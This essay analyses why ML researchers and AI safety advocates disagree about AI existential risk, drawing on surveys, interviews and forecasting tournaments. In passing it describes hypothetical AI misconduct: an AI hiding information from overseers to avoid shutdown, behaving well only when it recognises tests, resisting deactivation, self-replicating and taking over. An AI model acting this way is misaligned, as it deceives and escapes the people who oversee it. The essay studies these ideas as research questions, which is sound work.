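All respondents also got a fourth question, in which they had to assume that HLMI would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, in line with the other questions, but the mean was only 9%. The low mean is odd because "extremely bad" sounds broader than extinction and disempowerment. Some respondents may have thought that humanity could permanently lose its power and still be fairly comfortable, and put that outcome in a milder category. Having to make five numbers add up to 100 may also have restrained people who would otherwise have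 given very high answers.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the survey doesn't show how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. A headline that researchers see a 5% risk of extinction might therefore make safety advocates and researchers seem to agree when they don't. An advocate may read the figure as the chance that everyone dies, while the researcher who gave it was thinking about a permanent dictatorship.

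Even so, these wording changes had a much smaller effect than the changes to the timeline questions. The three means differ by at most 5 percentage points, and no median is above 10%. The middle half of the answers to the first version alone spanned 19 points. Adding work on bias to a list of examples of AI safety research had no detectable effect on support for prioritising such research.

### Five percent, or one in 15 million

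All four of those questions asked for percentages. A follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, suggests that asking for percentages may matter far more than the choice of words.

The institute had surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In the follow-up, the researchers first gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

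Later accounts mix these figures up. The estimate for extinction from all causes dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction from AI alone, the factor is 600,000, which Grace and colleagues describe as answers "nearly six orders of magnitude apart".

"Extinction" meant the same thing in both surveys, so a change in the word's meaning doesn't explain the collapse. It's hard to say what caused it, because the follow-up both replaced percentages with odds and added examples of rare events. Percentages may lead people to consider only numbers between 1 and 99, and reading about lightning and presidents may lead them to think that extinction is similarly unlikely. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the tournament, proposed separating the two effects by giving some people rare examples with percentages and others common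 examples with odds.

The follow-up tested only the public. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's experts because most of them already had views on the subject. The superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, should also be more comfortable with odds. Another commenter pointed out that even if the experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 10,000, the difference would still be enormous.

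AI Impacts defends the 5% figure from its survey with three arguments. If researchers meant something like 0.0001%, they would type 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they'd arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Finally, people who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher answers, although they've had more time to come across examples of rare events.

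The first argument isn't very good. It relies on such a large shift being hard to imagine, but the college graduates' median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. The last argument is better. If the percentage format alone produced the 5% figure, we would expect its effect to fade with reflection, and it doesn't seem to. None of this shows that the smaller numbers are more accurate, since a list of freak accidents can lower estimates just as a percentage scale can raise them.

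The apparent size of the effect depends on the scale. The estimated probability of AI-caused extinction drops by 2 percentage points, less than the 2.6-point gap between the tournament's AI experts (3%) and its superforecasters (0.38%). In log-odds, the drop is 13.3, more than six times the 2.1 gap between those groups. Such a large effect from a change of format should worry anyone who thinks log-odds are the right measure of disagreement about risk.

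One reaction is to stop using the numbers, as the title of the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends. Grace argues that even rough guesses are useful for some purposes. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and thousands of researchers giving answers of around 5% is good evidence against that, even if what they really believe is closer to 1% or 10%. This is a reasonable defence of a limited claim, but it wouldn't support a cost-benefit analysis that depended on whether the risk was 5% or 0.005%.

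### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

People who read survey results sometimes misunderstand a question that the respondents understood. This happened in 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

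*Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The experts had instead forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

The share of a panel expected to choose an answer can be very different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid. Another thinks there's a 23% chance of an explosion in AI abilities that everybody would call rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will choose "rapid". Both expect, on average, that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", but the first thinks there's no chance that most of the panel will, while the second thinks the chance is 23%. A critic in the comments compared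 this to an election forecast, where a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

One of the report's authors initially defended the wording. No fact will settle which of three invented scenarios came true, so it makes sense to score forecasters on how a panel will later judge the matter. That justifies asking the question, but not calling the answer a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the post, which now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

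The argument also suggested that a detailed scenario doesn't guarantee that everyone pictures the same thing. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make a cup of coffee and load the dishwasher. The critic thought there was less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of AI getting that far by the end of 2030. The report's author replied that some people believed the slow scenario had already been achieved. Both views are about the same several paragraphs, which professionals wrote to make clear what they were asking about. The two sides may disagree partly about what AI could do in 2025 and partly about how literally to take a phrase like "can handle".

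### From one group to two

The experiments show that changing the question can move answers within a single population by decades, or among the public by a factor of hundreds of thousands. They don't show that wording is what divides ML researchers from safety advocates. Calculating how much of that disagreement is about words requires answers from both groups, and the 2023 survey didn't treat safety advocates as a separate group. It also had no question about an undefined "AGI", so it doesn't show how even the ML researchers would answer with the term left open.

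Suppose a survey of safety advocates gave a median of 2035 for HLMI, 12 years before the ML researchers' date. If the word "occupations" delayed the advocates' forecast by as many years as it delayed the researchers', they would put FAOL at 2104 and the gap would still be 12 years. If they treated the two terms as equivalent, they would answer 2035 again and the gap would grow to 81 years. The 2023 results are consistent with both possibilities.

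The experiments show that comparing answers to different questions doesn't measure the disagreement, though most people measure it that way. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave 2040 as a median date for "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution. In the same year, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. The ML researchers' date was therefore either 20 or 124 years later than Cotra's, depending on which one someone quotes, but neither gap measures the disagreement, because Cotra was answering a third question.

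## Whether knowing the vocabulary reduces disagreement

Someone can understand every word of a clear question about losing control of advanced AI without having heard why control might fail. Some safety advocates suspect that many ML researchers are in this position and would worry more if they knew the concepts.

If the advocates are right that skeptics disagree because they don't know the concepts, the disagreement should shrink as skeptics learn them. But that wouldn't make it a verbal dispute, because a person who has never heard of instrumental convergence doesn't use the term in a different sense.

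### What ML researchers know

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines whether knowing the vocabulary reduces disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. The survey defined AGI for all respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

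For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Terms from ML itself are also often unfamiliar. About 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, although many of them presumably use this principle in their work.

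People can also have the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Field found that 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Since 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% of the sample must have both agreed and barely known it. The statement is a loose version of the idea, though, because it describes self-preservation as a spontaneous drive and not as a means to other goals.

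People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The most striking difference involved "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

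That comparison depends on very few people. About 26 respondents knew the term that well, so 15% of them is four people. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. None of those seven could have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. If all seven knew the term and we leave them out, the 15% rises to about 21%, and the remaining difference could plausibly be due to chance.

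The averages are also evidence against the idea that one missing concept divides the groups. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36. The averages on whether catastrophic risks are overstated were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57, in the same order. If skeptics doubted the risks mainly because they had missed the idea of self-preservation drives, the groups should have differed much more on the first question.

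### Does ignorance cause skepticism?

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. But people could also learn about the research because they are already concerned. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. They warn of the same problem, that people may think about the subject because they are concerned.

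Something else could cause both the reading and the concern. One obvious candidate is a job in AI safety, which requires the vocabulary and attracts worried people. Temperament could also explain both. Field cites ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Someone who enjoys thought experiments is more likely both to read the safety literature and to find it convincing.

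*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that most ML researchers implicitly assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence, rather than firmly believing that AGI is safe or far away. Someone with that attitude has little reason to learn the vocabulary, and learning it might not change the attitude.

Field also ran an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect.

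This is weak evidence that explanation doesn't work. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and Joy's isn't mainly about AI. Still, if reading Russell for five minutes were enough to convince skeptics, the experiment would probably have detected it.

### What people said after hearing the arguments

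People have a better chance of understanding an argument in a conversation than in a short text. For the project *Interviews*, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates picked 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences.

Gates explained the arguments in ordinary language and then asked for a reaction. In one example, an AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans and notices that some plans fail because people shut it down. It starts leaving information out of its memos so that people will approve its plans, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

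Of the 95 researchers who responded to the argument that highly intelligent systems will dangerously fail to "optimize exactly what their designers intended", 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. The split was 55 to 36 on the argument that such systems would have an incentive to prevent a shutdown. Many were unsure, and at least 18 called the first argument valid at one point and invalid at another.

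Researchers who had heard the term "AI alignment" were only slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument. About 57 had never heard it, and 30 of them (53%) accepted the argument, compared with about 64% of the 39 or so who had. In groups this small, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be chance. Not knowing the term didn't stop people from accepting the argument, and many who rejected it did so after hearing it explained.

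Their objections are a better guide to what the disagreement was about. Some disappear, at least partly, when restated without the contested words:

- **Perfect alignment isn't needed.** Gates had asked about systems that fail to do "exactly" what their designers intended. Few safety advocates think that every small deviation is dangerous, so part of this objection is to the word "exactly". The two sides may still disagree about how much deviation is tolerable.
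- **Humans have alignment problems too.** This uses "alignment" for conflicts between people as well as for the behaviour of machines. A substantive claim remains, which is that the damage from AI would be limited in the same way as the damage people do to each other.
- **Misuse is a bigger problem.** Seventeen researchers brought this up. It doesn't contradict the alignment argument at all unless they were also arguing about which problem deserves more attention.

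The other common objections are mostly substantive. Many researchers expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI, or to catch them in testing before release. Neither prediction depends on an unusual meaning of "alignment". A pessimist would reply that a capable system might behave well in tests because it recognised them, and defining the terms would not settle who is right. Nor would it settle the objection that humans or other AIs would oversee a system closely enough to stop it resisting shutdown.

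Some researchers objected that nobody would design an AI's objective in a way that led it to resist shutdown. They misunderstood the example if they thought that someone would have to program in a survival instinct, but they had a real disagreement with the argument if they thought that designers could write an objective that gave a system no reason to resist.

These categories are rough, because one person did most of the labelling and nobody systematically checked the labels. But the answers listed don't look like confusions that a glossary would clear up. Another 21 researchers thought that advanced AI of this kind would never exist, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it.

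Gates contacted most of the researchers again five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Almost all of those 12 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, which suggests that information makes more difference to people who lack it. But Gates didn't ask which way the researchers' beliefs had moved, and had no comparison group.

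### Experts who know the concepts and disagree

If missing concepts were the main obstacle to agreement, people who know them well should mostly agree. AI Impacts interviewed four such people who were optimistic anyway: the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and the safety researchers Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah. Shah summarised the conversations for the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2020.

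Christiano described in detail how an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people, then listed several ways the danger might never arise or might be fixed. He estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, which isn't the same as a 10% chance of catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is known for its pessimism, and Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as a caricature of the institute's view would suggest. Hanson expected progress to take centuries and thought that about a hundred people should work on the problem for now.

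Shah thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even if people concerned with the long-term future made no extra effort to prevent one. If AI's abilities jumped suddenly, Shah put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, but with much less confidence. Shah's biggest disagreement with the pessimists was therefore about how suddenly AI would improve, and people can argue about that without using the words "alignment" or "risk".

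According to Shah, the interviewees broadly agreed that ML researchers would try to fix the problems once they had better evidence of them. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed said something similar. People who know the literature and people who had never heard of alignment gave the same reason for optimism, so we can't dismiss it as a beginner's mistake.

Even among these experts, some of the disagreement was verbal. Christiano used "aligned" for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want, while MIRI had once defined an aligned AI as one that produces good outcomes when it runs, which is harder to achieve. But Shah thought the main disagreement was about whether trial and error would produce real solutions or only ones that appear to work.

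AI Impacts chose these people because they were optimistic, so the interviews can't show how common such views are among experts. Not all of them were optimistic by the standards of ML researchers, either. Shah's remaining 10% is twice the 5% median from the 2023 survey, although the questions were different. Knowing the arguments may lead many people to reject near-zero estimates but still leave plenty of room to disagree about how large the risk is.

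*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, reports a similar range of opinion from a broader set of interviews with 17 safety experts. Seven of them accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to current language models, while four expected something quite different. The others didn't necessarily disagree with either side, because not every topic came up in every interview.

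Some of this disagreement was also about words. The interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, and participants often said they preferred another definition. "Existential catastrophe" also covered very different events. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, but was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%.

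Other disagreements were not about definitions. Alex Turner argued that the takeover story relies on AI systems taking requests too literally, whereas language models usually do what people mean. Turner thought an AI might still take over, but only because a human had asked it to. The interviewer found the experts more divided than an outsider might expect, even though all of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The range of views would probably have been wider if anyone from MIRI had been available.

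Gleave took part in both sets of interviews. In the first, Gleave doubted that an AI could defeat humanity starting with no resources or legal protections. In the second, Gleave argued that even an AI with only human ability could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply. The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, but Gleave's emphasis changed a lot, and learning the vocabulary can't have been the reason.

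### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how much a single talk changed people's estimates. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

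Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Afterwards, they also rated how much they had already known about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
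| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate for the whole audience rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The more people already knew, the less the talk raised their estimates, and no self-described expert's estimate rose. Only two experts (20%) lowered their estimates, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend in that group weak (p = 0.25).

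The results support part of the ignorance explanation, because hearing the case made newcomers more worried. But before the event, people who knew more about the arguments didn't give significantly higher estimates. Afterwards, they gave lower ones on average (a correlation of −0.25), so hearing the same arguments left the groups further apart. In Field's survey, by contrast, people who knew more were slightly more concerned.

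The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and most of them worked outside academia, so the results may not apply to ML researchers. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The study doesn't show whether newcomers learned a concept they had lacked or simply trusted a confident speaker. If an equally good speaker had argued that AI was safe, the newcomers' estimates might have fallen just as easily.

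### Who is confused?

ML researchers often think that the people who are worried lack the relevant knowledge. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents in the 2023 survey how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%), and only 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all".

The question doesn't specify whose concerns. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. A researcher could believe that most members of the public get their fears from films and that Hinton and Bengio understand AI research well. So the 55% doesn't measure how many ML researchers think safety advocates are confused, although it does show why an advocate who tells researchers they haven't understood the problem may be told the same thing.

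Field's survey gives that reply some support, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ML concepts. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, while another complained that people think catastrophe is impossible.

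## Forecasts and structured debates with the terms fixed in advance

A forecasting tournament can test whether people disagree about AI because they use words differently or because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The organisers define an event before anyone gives a probability for it, and the forecasters then spend weeks or months explaining their reasoning to people who disagree.

### Four months of argument in 2022

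The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, who helped write up its forecasts of AI progress, the design encouraged participants to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved others' predictions.

By the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They think this would be puzzling if the forecasters had been patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody will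 check their answers for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Some readers blamed the tournament instead. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant reported not noticing anyone there with substantial expertise in machine learning.

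The tournament also shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In a later survey, forecasters estimated the chance of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that changes the world as profoundly. They also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year.

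| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AI can replace human labor, or has a similar effect, by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

If the three events were equivalent, the probabilities for 2070 would be at least as high as those for 2050. They are lower in both groups, so forecasters evidently thought Bostrom's approval was a much easier test to pass. The gap between the groups also shrinks from about 25 percentage points in the first row to 7 in the second. That difference doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is about words, because only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, compared with 23 in the later survey, and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy.

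### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned people

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller and more intense project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 "skeptics" from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. So the project compared safety advocates with good general forecasters, which isn't quite the same as comparing them with ML researchers.

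The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this might be the most important century in history, and most of the skeptics put questions to AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

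Everyone forecast the same event, an "existential catastrophe", which meant that humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but it is narrower than what many safety advocates mean. It excludes a world in which machines permanently rule over eight billion comfortable people. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which suggests that the narrowness of the definition affected the forecasts.

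The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to AI. The project began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when politicians were starting to take notice.

The two groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments for each side, and their lists for the opposing side mostly matched the arguments that side gave for itself. Both groups knew, for example, that the skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill every last person, and that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem.

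People can use every word in the same way and still start from opposite default assumptions. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The skeptics' own first argument had the same form, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. A concerned participant called these two ways of reasoning "default-failure" and "default-success".

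Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may be able to summarise an argument without the deepest understanding of it. Some participants still felt that the other group had misunderstood them. But if most of the disagreement had come from a missing concept or a word with two meanings, the participants should have discovered this during eight weeks of paid, moderated conversation.

### What would change their minds

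The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and might change people's estimates of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants then forecast the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Learning the answer would, on average, remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

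The forecasts of one such pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, show why the figure is so low. Blake, a skeptic, gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and Yael gave 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, leaving them further apart. If it didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. They expect to end up closer because both think METR probably won't find the abilities. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned people lowering their forecasts in that case.

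The 5% figure shows only that, among the questions the participants tried, no single one resolving by 2030 would do much to settle the dispute. The other 95% may still have something to do with facts about AI. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no single question could be expected to convert many skeptics. The participants also didn't say how they would react if several cruxes came true together.

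Even carefully worded cruxes left some room for interpretation. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine an incident that meets the criteria only on a technicality. One skeptic raised this worry about the METR question, saying the abilities might exist only in a very weak form. Some of the concerned participants also would not have been alarmed by a positive result, because it would show that the tests were working.

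The groups also disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential risk. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if that happened. One skeptic said the researchers thought very differently, so if their current views weren't convincing, a change of mind might not be either.

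Perhaps the clearest sign of a substantive dispute came from a question with almost no contested vocabulary, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was higher than the highest among the skeptics, 11.2%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for safety. Ten thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would suggest that dangerous AI was coming.

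### Broader outcomes and longer horizons

The disagreement looks quite different when the question covers more kinds of harm or a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
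|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 3.8 |
| Any of the set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Any of the set of bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.4 |

Broadening the outcome but keeping the 2100 deadline widens the gap in percentage points but makes it much narrower in log-odds. Only the much longer horizon brings the groups close on both scales. The concerned group put nearly all its probability of a bad outcome before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the next thousand years. For 2200 to 3023, the skeptics gave a 20% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group 1%.

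None of these changes measures how much of the disagreement is about words, because the terms were fixed every time and each row is about a different event. But the table shows how loose talk about "AI risk" could produce false agreement. A skeptic and a concerned participant could both say that AI has a substantial chance of ruining things, with 30% and 40% in mind, and not notice that one means this century and the other means the next ten centuries. The skeptics were also more worried about human misuse of AI, giving a 4% chance that it would badly reduce well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure.

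The groups also agreed about how capable AI was likely to become, a question that people often assume divides them. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which many people would call AGI. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never".

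The skeptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would master physical work much later than mental work. They also put the chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely at 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%. These are predictions about robots, costs and political decisions, so redefining "AGI" wouldn't reconcile the two groups.

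### Safety leaders and ML authors

Neither project compared safety advocates with ordinary ML researchers. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from two separate surveys. In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. In the 2023 survey of ML authors, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on which of the three extinction questions people answered.

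The wording is similar, but several differences make it hard to interpret the gap of 15 to 20 points:

- **Date.** More than two years of rapid AI progress separate the surveys. ML authors might give higher numbers now.
- **Time window.** The summit's question covered about 74 years. The ML authors considered either the next 100 years or no deadline at all, which should have made their answers higher, not lower. Giving both groups the same window would probably widen the gap.
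- **Cause.** The ML authors were judging the risk from AI, while the summit's question didn't specify a cause. One attendee said that most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.
- **Severity.** The 2023 questions asked about disempowerment that was "similarly permanent and severe", but the summit's left out severity. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.
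- **Selection.** People who think the danger is tiny rarely become leaders in preventing it. One critic estimated that the kinds of people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

The missing words about severity are the most likely source of a verbal difference. Some attendees gave a probability for a future they might not consider a catastrophe, and others didn't count such a future as disempowerment. This could explain several percentage points of the gap, but probably not most of it, since three-quarters of the attendees answered 14% or more, while roughly half or more of the ML authors answered below 10% on each version of their question.

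### Two dates for AGI

The attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. In April and May 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | Summit on Existential Security | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | Every primarily non-physical occupation |
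| Standard | Machines can do the whole job better than human workers | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Availability | Technically feasible, even if nobody adopts it | Commercially available |
| Median date | 2033 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Each definition is stricter than the other in some respects. LEAP's requires the machine to beat an excellent professional, and a single office job that is hard to automate could delay AGI. The summit's includes plumbing and cooking, and requires machines to do whole jobs for less money than people. One attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, so leaving out physical work would make the gap slightly larger.

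The 17-year difference also understates the disagreement. LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of that. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs and include the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists under the definition. They may not agree until some time after the machine is built, because they have to notice what it can do and decide that it meets every condition. The earlier confusion over LEAP's progress scenarios, when a forecast of votes appeared as a probability, shows how easy it is to forget that the panel decides the outcome.

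The institute's own summary defines AGI in two ways. The main text uses the definition in the table, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote is stricter about skill, since the best human is better than a 90th-percentile professional, but it sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation. Two people could therefore quote the 2050 forecast and mean different systems.

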